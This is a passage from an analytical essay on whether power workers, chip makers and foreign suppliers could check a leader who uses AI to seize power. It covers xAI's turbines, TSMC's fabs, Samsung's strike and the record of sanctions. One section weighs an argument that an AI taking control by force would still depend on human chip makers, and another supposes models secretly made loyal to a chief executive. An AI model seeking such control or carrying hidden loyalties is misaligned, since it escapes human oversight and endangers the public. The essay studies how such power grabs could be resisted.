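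Emails from the state regulator showed that xAI had installed 59 gas turbines without permits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. Campaigners sued. The company agreed in July to remove 69 turbines over the following year, Skidmore reports, but Mississippi had already approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines with a total capacity of 1.2 GW. The permit dispute may have cost the company money and delayed it, but the computers kept running. Officials who can withhold a permit have little leverage over an operator that builds first, unless a court or the police will also enforce the rule.

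On-site power shifts a data centre's dependence from a utility's thousands of employees to a few dozen specialists. While Colossus 2 made its own electricity, a strike by TVA's control-room staff or line workers would not have stopped it, but it relied on a pipeline company for gas and on technicians to keep dozens of turbines running. Turbines of this size typically need a major overhaul after 25,000 to 30,000 hours, or about three years of continuous use. With 41 turbines, one would be due nearly every month, and the maker's engineers often do the work.

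The site has both its own turbines and a grid connection, so a refusal by workers at either source does much less harm. SpaceX has also been buying for the long term. The Next Web reports $2.8 billion of further turbine purchases, and $697 million that xAI spent on large Tesla batteries over two years. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, still lists power, water, chips and telecommunications among the things its AI business can't grow without.

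Private generation would help a chief executive attempting a power grab more than it would help a president. A chief executive who defied the government would be much safer with his own power plant, because the government could order a public utility to disconnect him. A president already appoints the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and in 2025 Trump dismissed several of its members. A president could also decide who loses power in a shortage. A 2025 Texas law lets grid operators cut off new large users, including data centres, before homes in an emergency. An emergency decree could reverse that order, so that if power workers refused to cooperate, households would suffer most of the outages while the AI kept running.

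### How much these workers could do

Operators find data-centre staff hard to replace. More than half of respondents to the Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) had difficulty finding qualified candidates. But individual sites can still be fully staffed during an industry-wide shortage. A ruler who needed to keep only three sites running could move technicians there from the other thirty.

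He could also afford to pay. The Texas campus is expected to cost more than $24 billion. Paying each of its 500 permanent employees $1 million a year would cost $500 million, about 2 per cent of that. Pay is already rising, since 55 per cent of organisations told the Uptime Institute (2025) that their salary spending had risen in a year.

The workers' main weakness is probably difficulty coordinating. Half of the people in a typical building may work for contractors, and managers most often named junior and middle-ranking operations staff as the group with the highest turnover. Someone who objects to his employer's plans can therefore leave for a better job more easily than he can stay and organise a refusal. Operators with constant departures also have to write their procedures down clearly, which helps strangers to take over. The workplace is full of cameras and locked doors, and each entry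 leaves a record.

Force can keep a few essential energy workers at their posts. When Russian troops seized the Chernobyl site in February 2022, they held some 200 technicians and guards there, most of them for more than three weeks without relief. The staff kept looking after the nuclear waste because they understood the consequences of stopping better than their captors did. At the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia captured a week later, Ukrainian engineers worked under armed guard while many colleagues left. The workforce fell from about 11,000 before the war to roughly 4,500 in two years. The occupiers kept enough people to look after the six reactors, but all of them had stopped supplying electricity by September 2022. Fighting had damaged the power lines, so the loss of staff was at most part of the reason.

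Grid operators could do the most to resist in the first days after a coup, because their absence would cause problems within hours. But they are few enough that a ruler could put them under guard or replace them with supervisors. A ruler with spare computing capacity would lose much of his AI only if data-centre technicians stayed away for months and persuaded the chip maker's service engineers to do the same.

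## Workers, tools and materials for making chips

A data centre that loses chips every month eventually needs new ones, and very few companies can make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors. It prints their finest patterns with machines that only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, can build. Three companies make the fast memory that the processors need. A ruler whose AI ran on these chips would depend on several hundred thousand people, most of them abroad.

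### From design to finished chip

Engineers first design the chip in software, which usually takes a large team a few years. Specialists then turn the design into several dozen masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. In the fab, a lithography machine uses a mask to project the pattern onto a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across and coated with light-sensitive photoresist. A developing liquid washes away some of the resist, and the rest protects the surface beneath it. Other machines etch the exposed areas, deposit new films a few atoms thick and polish the surface flat for the next layer. A wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times, in a thousand or more steps that take about three months.

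Printing a chip's finest layers requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML's machine makes this light by firing a laser at some 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, and collects it with curved mirrors because glass would absorb it.

Testers then touch each chip with fine needles to find the ones that work. Packaging joins a working processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in their own fabs.

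| Step | Who does the work | What runs out or wears out |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers at Nvidia and other designers | Licences for design software |
| Masks | Specialists at the fab or a mask maker | Masks and their protective films |
| Lithography | Fab technicians, ASML's service engineers | Photoresist, tin, mirrors, laser parts |
| Etching and deposition | Fab technicians, toolmakers' service engineers | Gases, chemicals, polishing pads, chamber parts |
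| Testing | Test engineers and operators | Needles |
| Memory | Staff of the three memory makers | The same materials as in other fabs |
| Packaging | Technicians at TSMC or a packaging firm | Base boards, solder, memory stacks |

A chip has to be designed only once, since a fab can keep printing the same chip for years. The other steps need people and materials continuously. TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists five major suppliers each for wafers, chemicals, lithographic materials, gases and polishing materials. Workers at any one supplier would therefore have limited leverage, because TSMC could buy more from the other four, although testing a substitute can take months. There is no substitute, however, for ASML's EUV machines.

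### What people do in an automated fab

In a modern fab, wafers travel between machines in sealed pods on overhead tracks, and almost nobody carries them. Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026), which describes a TSMC video of the company's first Arizona plant, reports about 700 pods and about 3,000 engineers, technicians and support staff. Software assigns wafers to machines. According to TSMC's annual report, AI also checks for defects, monitors for failing equipment and helps engineers analyse what went wrong.

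TSMC still employs more than 90,000 people, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. Roughly half are engineers and other professionals, and perhaps a third are technicians. In Arizona, TSMC doesn't require technicians to have a college degree and trains them itself.

Much of the technicians' work is maintenance. Etching leaves residue inside a machine, so they regularly have to open it, clean it, replace worn parts and run test wafers until the results are stable. When defects appear, engineers have to find which of a thousand steps caused them, perhaps by noticing that all the bad wafers went through one machine just after its last cleaning. They also keep adjusting the process to reduce defects or suit a new customer's design.

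A fab could run for days without changing its process, but each machine that broke down or drifted out of adjustment would slow the rest.

### Why yield depends on experience

Yield is the share of chips that work. In the simplest model, defects land on a wafer at random and one is enough to ruin a chip, so

Y = e^(−A × D),

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. If D is 0.1, a phone chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 90 per cent and an AI processor of 8 square centimetres a yield of 45 per cent. If D doubles, the phone chip's yield falls only to 82 per cent but the AI processor's falls to 20. Makers recover some of the loss by including spare circuits and switching off faulty ones. Even so, a fab that lost its best engineers would probably lose AI chips before it lost simpler ones.

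Some of what those engineers know is tacit. In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng imagines a machine that runs slightly hotter than its specification, which the morning shift corrects for without anyone writing it down. The blogger's main evidence is that TSMC and Samsung use the same ASML machines, but in 2025 TSMC's yield on 3-nanometre chips was 90 per cent or more and Samsung's was about 50 per cent.

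That comparison is weaker than it looks because the figures are outside estimates, Samsung used a newer kind of transistor, and yields are hard to compare unless the chips are the same size. The essay also gives TSMC an early average yield of 80 per cent on the 5-nanometre generation, but that came from a test chip of about 18 square millimetres. By the formula, an 80 per cent yield on a chip that small implies about 1.2 defects per square centimetre, and at that rate only about one in 20,000 AI processors of 8 square centimetres would work. The gap between the two companies is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and experience may explain only part of it.

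Tacit knowledge also moves between companies and into written procedures. After the engineer Liang Mong-song left TSMC for Samsung, Samsung caught up with TSMC for one generation of chips, and Taiwanese courts found that he had passed on trade secrets. TSMC's annual report describes software that turns years of manufacturing experience into standard procedures. The company does this to keep its fabs consistent, but each written procedure also makes the people who knew it slightly easier to replace.

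### Copying a fab to Arizona

TSMC announced in May 2020 that it would build a fab in Phoenix, and the fab began mass production in the last quarter of 2024. In 2023 the company had warned of a delay and blamed a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the machines. It brought in experienced workers from Taiwan, which local building unions opposed. The New York Times reported in August 2024 that these workers made up about half of the plant's 2,200 employees. More than 600 Americans went to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months of training, according to dnhkng.

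The transfer seems to have worked. Yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to an announcement by the City of Phoenix. Mail.ru's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США* reports that TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told Reuters they are no worse than at the flagship Taiwanese fab. Both statements reflect the company's own claims. Its accounts are somewhat better evidence, and they show that the site made a profit of about $514 million in 2025, its first full year of mass production, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026).

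The second fab has taken about as long. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) planned to start making 3-nanometre chips there in 2026. It later delayed the start to 2028, then brought it forward to 2027, according to Construction Owners. TSMC began mass-producing such chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, so Arizona will be nearly five years behind. Huang said the newest processes would always start in Taiwan.

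In late 2026, one of TSMC's Arizona fabs was producing chips. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that machines were due to start arriving at the second fab in the last quarter of the year and at the third in September 2027, and that workers were preparing the ground for the fourth. *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that TSMC planned to break ground on a fifth phase on 4 December. The planned investment has grown from $12 billion to $265 billion.

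The shortage of workers persists despite more money. Huang described the number of available construction workers as a physical limit, and TSMC has had trouble getting visas for overseas staff. TSMC had already sent nearly all its available teams in Taiwan to new fabs, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*. t.media cites an estimate that 67,000 jobs in the American chip industry could go unfilled by 2030, and reports that a third of the industry's workers are already 55 or older.

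The Arizona fabs show that a country can acquire this knowledge in about five years if the people who have it are willing to teach. The company had nearly every advantage, including government support, eager customers and an existing process to copy. A president who had just seized power would have trouble recruiting the same Taiwanese teachers, but would need them much less if the Arizona fabs were already running with thousands of trained staff.

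### The strike threat at Samsung

Samsung Electronics provides the best recent evidence of how much chip workers can disrupt production by refusing to work. On the night of 23 April 2026, many of them skipped a shift after a rally for higher pay. The union said that output of foundry chips, which Samsung makes to other companies' designs, fell by 58 per cent and memory output by 18 per cent, according to Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (2026). The union had an interest in reporting large drops.

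Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* reports that the losses ranged from 3 to 33 per cent across memory lines and from 43 to 74 per cent across foundry lines. According to the newspaper, memory lines lost less because they make a few standard products and are highly automated once stable, whereas foundry lines may make hundreds of designs at once and need skilled people at many steps. TSMC does only foundry work and says it made 12,682 different products in 2025. A walkout there might therefore reduce output more than one at a memory maker, although the lines that make a few AI processor designs in huge volumes may be more like memory lines.

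The union then called an 18-day strike starting 21 May. According to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung starts winding down chip production six days before planned 18-day strike*, more than 43,000 people had signed up by 14 May, over half of Samsung's chip division, and the company had started feeding fewer wafers into its lines. Wafers spoil if they wait too long between steps, so a sudden stop can destroy months of work. An analyst quoted in the article expected the lines to need another two to three weeks to recover after the strike. Fortune (2026) reported that Samsung thought a full shutdown was possible.

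On 18 May a court ordered Samsung's unions not to interfere with work that protects equipment and wafers, including loading new wafers, and to let it continue at normal staffing. About 7,000 people had to stay at work, according to 송 (2026) in *Court limits Samsung strike over semiconductor risks*, which is roughly a tenth of the chip division. The union's lawyers argued that weekend staffing, which is lower, would satisfy the order, but Samsung disputed this. The prime minister raised the possibility of emergency arbitration, which would have suspended the strike for 30 days, according to Thubron in *Samsung avoids worst-case strike scenario as court restricts union action*.

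AP's *Samsung's Union Puts off Strike After Reaching Wage Deal with Company* reports that on 20 May the union suspended the strike before it began, in return for a deal on bonuses. One night's absence and a credible threat to strike had brought the government of a large economy into the negotiations. In July 2024 a smaller union at Samsung had struck for more than three weeks, and the company reported no loss of output.

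The Samsung workers used their leverage to get more money, after turning down a one-time bonus that could have been worth about $340,000 each because they wanted one every year. The deal they reached then divided them. A union of employees outside the chip business asked a court to suspend the deal and lost (권, 2026, *법원, 삼성전자 DX노조 '임금협약 효력정지' 가처분 기각*, a Korean court report). The main union lost so many members that it reportedly no longer represented a majority of the staff (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*). A ruler who needed chip workers could plausibly keep many of them at work by paying some of them very well.

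People who know nothing about chips can also hold up a fab during its construction. *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026) reports that a strike by South Korean ready-mixed concrete drivers in June 2026 stalled construction at Samsung and SK Hynix sites. The drivers' leverage at each site ends once the concrete is in place.

### Would a powerful AI still need chip makers?

dnhkng argues in *The Silicon Leash* that even an AI far more capable than people would depend on human chip makers for at least 10 to 20 years. Nobody can design a way around ASML's monopoly, the essay says, or around fabs that cost $20 billion to $40 billion each and take three to five years to build. An AI that took control by force would also lose the tacit knowledge, because it could not extract it from people who refused to cooperate. If this is right, the same dependence would restrain a ruler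 who relied on AI.

Some of the essay's figures hold up. The four and a half years taken to build a fab in Arizona is within its range, and ASML's own account of EUV development, about €6 billion over 17 years, roughly matches the essay's. A footnote about neon is misleading. It says that modern EUV production at 5 nanometres and below doesn't use neon, but most layers of those chips are still made with older ultraviolet lasers that do. According to the same footnote, Ukraine supplied at least half of the world's chip-grade neon until its two main producers closed in March 2022, and the industry avoided shortages through stocks and recycling. That counts against the essay, because the fabs kept running after losing a supposedly essential supplier.

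None of these figures supports an estimate of 10 or 20 years. The essay seems to rely on the 17 years ASML took to invent its machine, but a later builder would be copying it. An AI or a ruler could also set up fabs, toolmakers and chemical plants at the same time, so the total time would depend on the slowest. If skilled people cooperate, five to ten years seems a more defensible guess at today's pace, and it could be much shorter if AI speeds up engineering. Without cooperation it could be longer, though the Soviet prison laboratories suggest that a state can get difficult technical work from captives.

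The argument's main weakness is that existing chips keep working when the supply of new ones stops. At the failure rates that IBM reported for its AI systems, 40 per cent would still be running after 18 months to four years without repairs. Better software could also make up for the losses. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard falls about threefold a year. If that continued and 2 per cent of chips failed each month, the 78 per cent left after a year could do 2.3 times as much as the original stock could at the start (0.78 × 3). At 5 per cent a month, the figure would be 1.6 times. Software would probably improve more slowly without new chips for experiments, but a ruler satisfied with his existing model would not need it to improve.

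The delay between a strike and its effects further weakens chip workers' position. A walkout can halve a fab's output in one night, but the wafers it stops would have taken weeks or months to become finished chips, and more time to be installed in a data centre. So a president who cancelled an election would not feel the loss during the days when other people were deciding whether to obey him.

Chip makers have much more leverage over a ruler with foreign rivals, because those rivals would outgrow him if they could keep buying chips and he could not. Whether he lost access to chips would depend more on governments than on fab workers, since a process engineer in Taiwan cannot take back processors already in Texas, but her government can block new shipments.

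## Foreign suppliers as a check on a national power grab

Foreign governments could withhold more than chips from a ruler. Lithography machines, memory, chemicals, magnets and batteries all pass through a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can cut others off. In principle, foreign states could use these chokepoints to stop or undo a seizure of power. They have used them often in recent years, but mostly in trade and security disputes, and their record against coups is mixed.

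### Who controls which supplies

TSMC earned 72.5 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 per cent. In 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91 per cent, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). China also supplied 99 per cent of the world's gallium, a metal used in radio and power chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*.

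The table's figures for South Korea and Japan deserve less trust because they come from two anonymous websites, SiliconWatch (2026) and Closelook (2026). The figures for design software and batteries are rounded industry estimates, and the timings are rough guesses.

| Country | Chokepoint | Share of world supply | What a cut-off would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | Fabs lose parts and service, and machines fail over months |
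| Taiwan | Contract chipmaking | 72.5% (TSMC alone) | New data centres stop at once, old ones decline over years |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | 56% of one recent type (SK Hynix alone) | The same as for Taiwan |
| Japan | Blank EUV masks | 91% | Fabs run short within months |
| Japan | Silicon wafers | 53% | Fabs run short within months |
| United States | Chip-design software | About 70% | New designs stall, existing chips keep working |
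| China | Refined rare earths for magnets | 91% | Makers of motors run short within weeks or months |
| China | Battery cells | Over 75% | Makers of drones run short within months |

Every country in the table also imports something essential from another. China has 24 per cent of the world's wafer fabrication but only 3 per cent of the world's chip design software and reusable circuit designs, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025). Any of these countries could therefore hurt the others and suffer in return.

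### How a hub becomes a weapon

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain why a few states have this power. Economic networks tend to grow unevenly, because newcomers go where most others already are. A new bank joins the payment network that other banks use, and a young engineer learns the design software that employers already have. As a result, most of the traffic passes through a few hubs.

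Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A state can exploit a network hub if it has legal authority over the hub and the laws and agencies to give its operators orders. It can then cut others off or collect information from the traffic. That information could help outsiders notice preparations for a coup, for instance if a supplier saw a presidential guard ordering far more drone motors than its duties required.

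The hub can be outside the state's own territory. Because ASML's machines contain American technology, the United States claims the right to restrict their sale and repair anywhere under its Foreign Direct Product Rule.

### Recent cut-offs and their effects

In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML from selling an EUV machine to China. The United States then restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. It tightened the rules every year until December 2024 and has made no substantive update since, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 per cent to almost nothing, partly because Beijing also barred its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*.

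These controls have slowed China's chipmakers but not stopped them. In 2023 the Chinese technology company Huawei began selling a phone with a processor that SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, had made using older lithography machines.

China's own cut-off worked faster. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. In May, Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it was short of magnets. In October, China announced a much broader rule that would require foreign companies to get its permission before exporting products containing more than 0.1 per cent Chinese rare-earth material by value. President Trump responded by threatening a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software.

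Both governments had backed down by early November. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States reportedly delayed a rule that would have applied its own export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* reports that Chinese rare-earth exports rose 75 per cent between September and October after falling for three months. However, the April licences stayed in force, and China has since extended the pause only to 10 January 2027. Its separate ban on exports for American military use remains, according to an analyst quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

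This is good evidence that a cut-off can hurt even the world's largest economy within weeks. But China was asking for changes to trade policy, which a president can make without giving up anything he cares much about. A ruler would tolerate far more closed car plants before giving in to a foreign demand to resign.

The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes cheap chips for cars and other products, hurt both sides. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of its main decisions, citing risks to economic security under its Chinese owner, Wingtech. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Europe but packages most of its chips in China, and within days Beijing blocked exports of the packaged chips. Honda had to stop a plant in Mexico. The Netherlands suspended its order on 19 November after talks with China, but court measures still kept Wingtech from controlling the company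 (Avcioglu, 2026, *Chinese chip firm Wingtech files lawsuit against Nexperia Netherlands over control dispute*).

Nexperia then split. Its Chinese plants stopped taking instructions from the Netherlands and have been testing Chinese wafers to replace European ones, while a Chinese court has frozen $318 million of Nexperia's assets until 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. In November 2026 Nexperia began a $2 billion claim against Wingtech and others, accusing them of building a separate supply chain, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) in the Chinese state-affiliated Global Times. At first each half could hurt the other by withholding supplies the other lacked. If the Chinese plants replace the European wafers, the Dutch side will have much less to withhold in the next dispute.

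### China's attempt to build its own machines

The largest effort to escape a chokepoint is China's programme to replace ASML. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has begun producing immersion lithography machines, the older type that most chip layers still need. It plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. ASML makes about 130 a year (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*), so Aishengna's planned output for both years would equal about ten weeks of ASML's. The machines also need more testing and perform less well.

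EUV is much further away. In October 2026 a Chinese startup showed a 15-watt prototype light source, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's current machines use sources of about 500 watts, and a weaker source exposes wafers more slowly. The startup promises commercial use in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes experts who doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them suspects that the announcements are meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless.

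American politicians want to tighten the restrictions while the gap lasts. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt American rules on chipmaking tools, including a ban on servicing machines already in China's most advanced fabs. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect those machines to stop working within a year without service. But it notes that ASML's service engineers in China are mostly Chinese and could change employers. Spare parts would be harder to replace.

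The bill could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise" in December, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) from People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an obvious interest in the disagreement. The dispute shows how hard joint action can be, even among allies who have worked together on the same restrictions since 2019.

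### What it would take to stop a coup

For foreign suppliers to check a power grab, several things would have to be true at once:

- The suppliers notice the seizure of power and agree that it is illegitimate.
- Enough of them act together that the ruler can't buy the same goods elsewhere.
- The shortage begins before the ruler finds a substitute, and early enough to matter.
- The ruler can't retaliate so heavily that the suppliers give in.

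Governments often avoid calling a coup a coup. US law restricts aid to governments that take power in one, but after Egypt's army removed the elected president in July 2013, Washington never formally decided whether that was a coup. Soldiers overthrew Niger's president in July 2023, and Washington did not call it a coup until October. An executive coup backed by a friendly court ruling would be easier to excuse, and gradual backsliding would give foreigners no single event to respond to.

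An embargo is easier to organise when fewer countries control the supply. The Dutch government can block exports of ASML's machines from the Netherlands by itself. But if five countries could each supply all the batteries a ruler needed, an embargo would work only if all five joined. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of joining, all five would join only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

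Whether and when a foreign supply cutoff causes a shortage depends on how long the ruler's stocks last and how long a substitute takes to arrive. If stocks last a year and the substitute takes three years, the shortage runs from the end of the first year to the end of the third. If the substitute takes nine months, there is no shortage. Installed AI chips fail only gradually, so a chip shortage would probably come too late to help anyone resisting in the first weeks of a power grab.

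### The record of sanctions against coup governments

Outsiders have often tried to reverse coups by cutting off trade, money or fuel. The cases below give an idea of the range.

| Target | What outsiders did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lesotho, 1986 | South Africa, which surrounds it, blocked its borders | The army overthrew the government within three weeks |
| Haiti, 1991–94 | Trade embargo, later a UN oil embargo | The generals stayed until American troops were on their way |
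| Guatemala, 1993 | The US suspended aid and threatened trade privileges | President Serrano, who had shut Congress, fell within a week |
| Mali, 2022 | Neighbours closed borders and froze its money | The generals promised elections, sanctions ended, and no election followed |
| Niger, 2023–24 | Neighbours closed borders, and Nigeria cut off electricity | The generals stayed, and the sanctions ended after seven months |

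Niger's case is the most relevant to supplies. Nigeria provided about 70 per cent of Niger's electricity, and cutting it off caused long blackouts. But military governments in Mali and Burkina Faso took Niger's side, and Niger's generals did not have to face an election. A new solar plant near the capital also began working that autumn and replaced a little of the missing supply. Foreign suppliers may use their power to install a ruler as well as to remove one. In Lesotho, apartheid South Africa wanted a government that would expel South Africa's opponents.

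In the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg judged that sanctions had succeeded in 31 per cent of 80 attempts to change a regime or promote democracy. Many of these attempts had nothing to do with coups, and "success" means that the sanctions contributed something to a result the senders wanted. The political scientist Robert Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 successes among 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He thought that in most of the others, either force had decided the outcome or the target had never conceded.

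Nikolay Marinov took a more direct approach in 2005 by comparing how long leaders stayed in office with and without sanctions. He found that sanctions raised a leader's risk of losing office by about 28 per cent. This is a relative increase, so a leader with a 10 per cent chance of losing power each year would face a 12.8 per cent chance under sanctions, and his chance of falling within three years would rise from 27 to 34 per cent. Together, these findings suggest that sanctions help a little on average and are sometimes decisive, usually when the ruler is already weak.

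The sanctions in these studies also fell mostly on weak countries. Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman, in *Not All Dictators Are Equal* (2015), studied American and European sanctions on authoritarian states from 1990 to 2010. They found that coups were most likely to provoke sanctions, but that governments were more willing to punish states that were vulnerable, or poor and with few ties to the world economy. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how sanctions would work on a rich state at the centre of the chip industry, because few governments have tried to coerce such a state.

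Foreign pressure has mostly worked through people inside the target country. In Guatemala, business leaders feared losing access to the American market and turned against Serrano, the constitutional court ruled against him, and the army then enforced the court's ruling. Partial automation would weaken this channel, because a ruler who needed fewer officers and businesspeople could let more of them suffer without losing power. Foreign pressure would then have to depend more on direct shortages of chips, parts or electricity.

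### A coup in a country that imports its chips

Suppose a president cancels an election and sends out police drones in a country of 60 million people that makes no AI chips. He rents much of his computing power from American companies and buys his drones, batteries and motors from China.

American companies could cut off the rented services within hours, which is faster than an embargo on goods. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's computers to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere. To avoid being cut off, a careful president would buy chips before the coup and run models that anyone can download, which no developer can withdraw. These might be worse than the models he had rented, but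 sorting camera footage for the police doesn't require the best models.

A coup leader's next problem would be spare parts. If a fifth of his drones broke down each month and he had six months of spares, he would begin to run short in the seventh month. Whether he ran short at all would depend on China, which usually treats coups as other countries' internal affairs and kept trading with Myanmar's generals after they took power in 2021. Chinese companies could also sell him AI chips, though less advanced ones. His American chips would need the makers' service engineers, and without them the chips would gradually fail over several years.

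So the embargo most likely to hold would cover the products the coup leader needs least urgently, and one that could ground his drones would need China's cooperation. The threat of sanctions might still matter a good deal before the coup. Officers who expected their savings to be frozen and their equipment to fail would have more reason to doubt that the coup would last, and so less reason to join it. A credible commitment made in advance is therefore probably more useful than sanctions imposed later, because it would reach soldiers while they were still deciding.

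### A coup in the United States

The same tools would work much less well against an American ruler. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 per cent, though the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. A ruler who seized the American government would already have most of this computing power on his territory, along with Nvidia and the leading AI companies.

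Suppliers would also risk a great deal by cutting off the United States, which has about 28,500 troops in South Korea and more than 50,000 in Japan, and provides most of Taiwan's imported weapons. A Taiwanese government that blocked chips to Washington would be defying the country it relies on to deter a Chinese invasion. ASML buys lasers for its machines from its subsidiary Cymer, whose factory is in California, so if the Dutch tried to withhold the machines, a president could interrupt their production. Europe also depends on American cloud services and payment companies.

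A united embargo could, though, sharply reduce the American share of AI computing power. Suppose the United States has 75 units of computing power and the rest of the world 25, and that the total is doubling every year. If every new chip went to other countries and 2 per cent of American chips failed each month, both sides would have about 66 units after six months. If other countries could find power and buildings for only a third of the new chips, they would catch up after about a year. The example leaves out Arizona's fabs, which would keep supplying the ruler, and assumes that foreign fabs could keep making American-designed chips.

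This is the best argument that foreign states could restrain an American ruler. He would soon lose the lead that made him dangerous to other countries. Losing it would protect Americans much less, since he could police his own population with a fraction of what he already had.

He would also have reason to act before the lead disappeared. Davidson and colleagues warn that a coup in the country furthest ahead in AI could extend its leaders' control over the rest of the world, for instance if they stopped other states from developing powerful AI or invented weapons that changed the military balance. They add that outside powers could prevent plotters who control only one state from making their rule permanent, unless treaties against interference had also become permanent. On this view, foreign resistance works only before one country has pulled far ahead.

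80,000 Hours observes that no country earns more than about a quarter of the world's income, so for now the rest of the world is large enough to matter. In its fictional scenario, however, the American economy triples by 2035 while other countries stagnate. Foreign suppliers would then depend on the American economy far more than it depended on them.

China would be the supplier least afraid of American retaliation. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker whose customers include many police departments, over its sales to Taiwan. Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone for months. But Beijing would be more likely to bargain with an American usurper than to defend the American constitution. It might keep supplying batteries in exchange for concessions over Taiwan.

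### Data centres in several democracies

One proposed safeguard is to build the largest AI data centres in several democracies, so that nobody who seized a single government would control most of the computing power. If one country held all of it and had a 1 per cent chance of a coup in a given decade, there would be a 1 per cent chance that plotters gained control of everything. If five countries held equal shares and each had the same independent risk, the chance of at least one coup would rise to nearly 5 per cent, but a single coup would give plotters only a fifth of the total. The chance of coups in three of the five would be about one in 100,000.

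The five may not be independent. If they all ran models from one company, and its chief executive had secretly made those models loyal to himself, their being in different places would not protect anyone from him.

Hosting a data centre also gives a country less control than it seems to. An American company with a data centre in Norway can usually manage the computers from the United States, delete what is on them or refuse to update them. Norway could cut off the electricity, as Turkey did to the American section of Incirlik air base after the failed coup of July 2016. The base, where the United States was reportedly storing about 50 nuclear bombs, ran on generators for about a week. The United States kept control of the bombs, but Turkey could make the base much harder to run.

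For the safeguard to work, host governments would probably need their own copies of the best models, the legal right to run them in an emergency, and staff who knew how. The American government and the AI companies have strong reasons to refuse to provide copies, because each one gives spies another chance to steal the model. Without copies, the hosts could still usefully deny a usurper some of his computing power through their control of the data centres, but they couldn't keep up with him.

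### How fear of dependence weakens the check

Each time a state uses a chokepoint, other states have more reason to escape it. When Japan restricted exports of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea in 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Korean fabs kept running on stocks and other suppliers, and the South Korean government paid companies to make the materials at home. In July 2025, three months after China's rare-earth controls began, the American defence department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine. The department also guaranteed the company a minimum price and backed a large new magnet factory, which the company planned to open in 2028.

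Replacing an import can take a long time. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2025 that no Western gallium project would reach a useful scale within a year, and China may need a decade to replace imported EUV machines. ASML has to keep improving its machines to stay ahead, and it can afford to partly because it sells to so many countries. But even before a replacement is ready, a government that has put money into a domestic industry will accept a shortage more readily if it expects the shortage to end.

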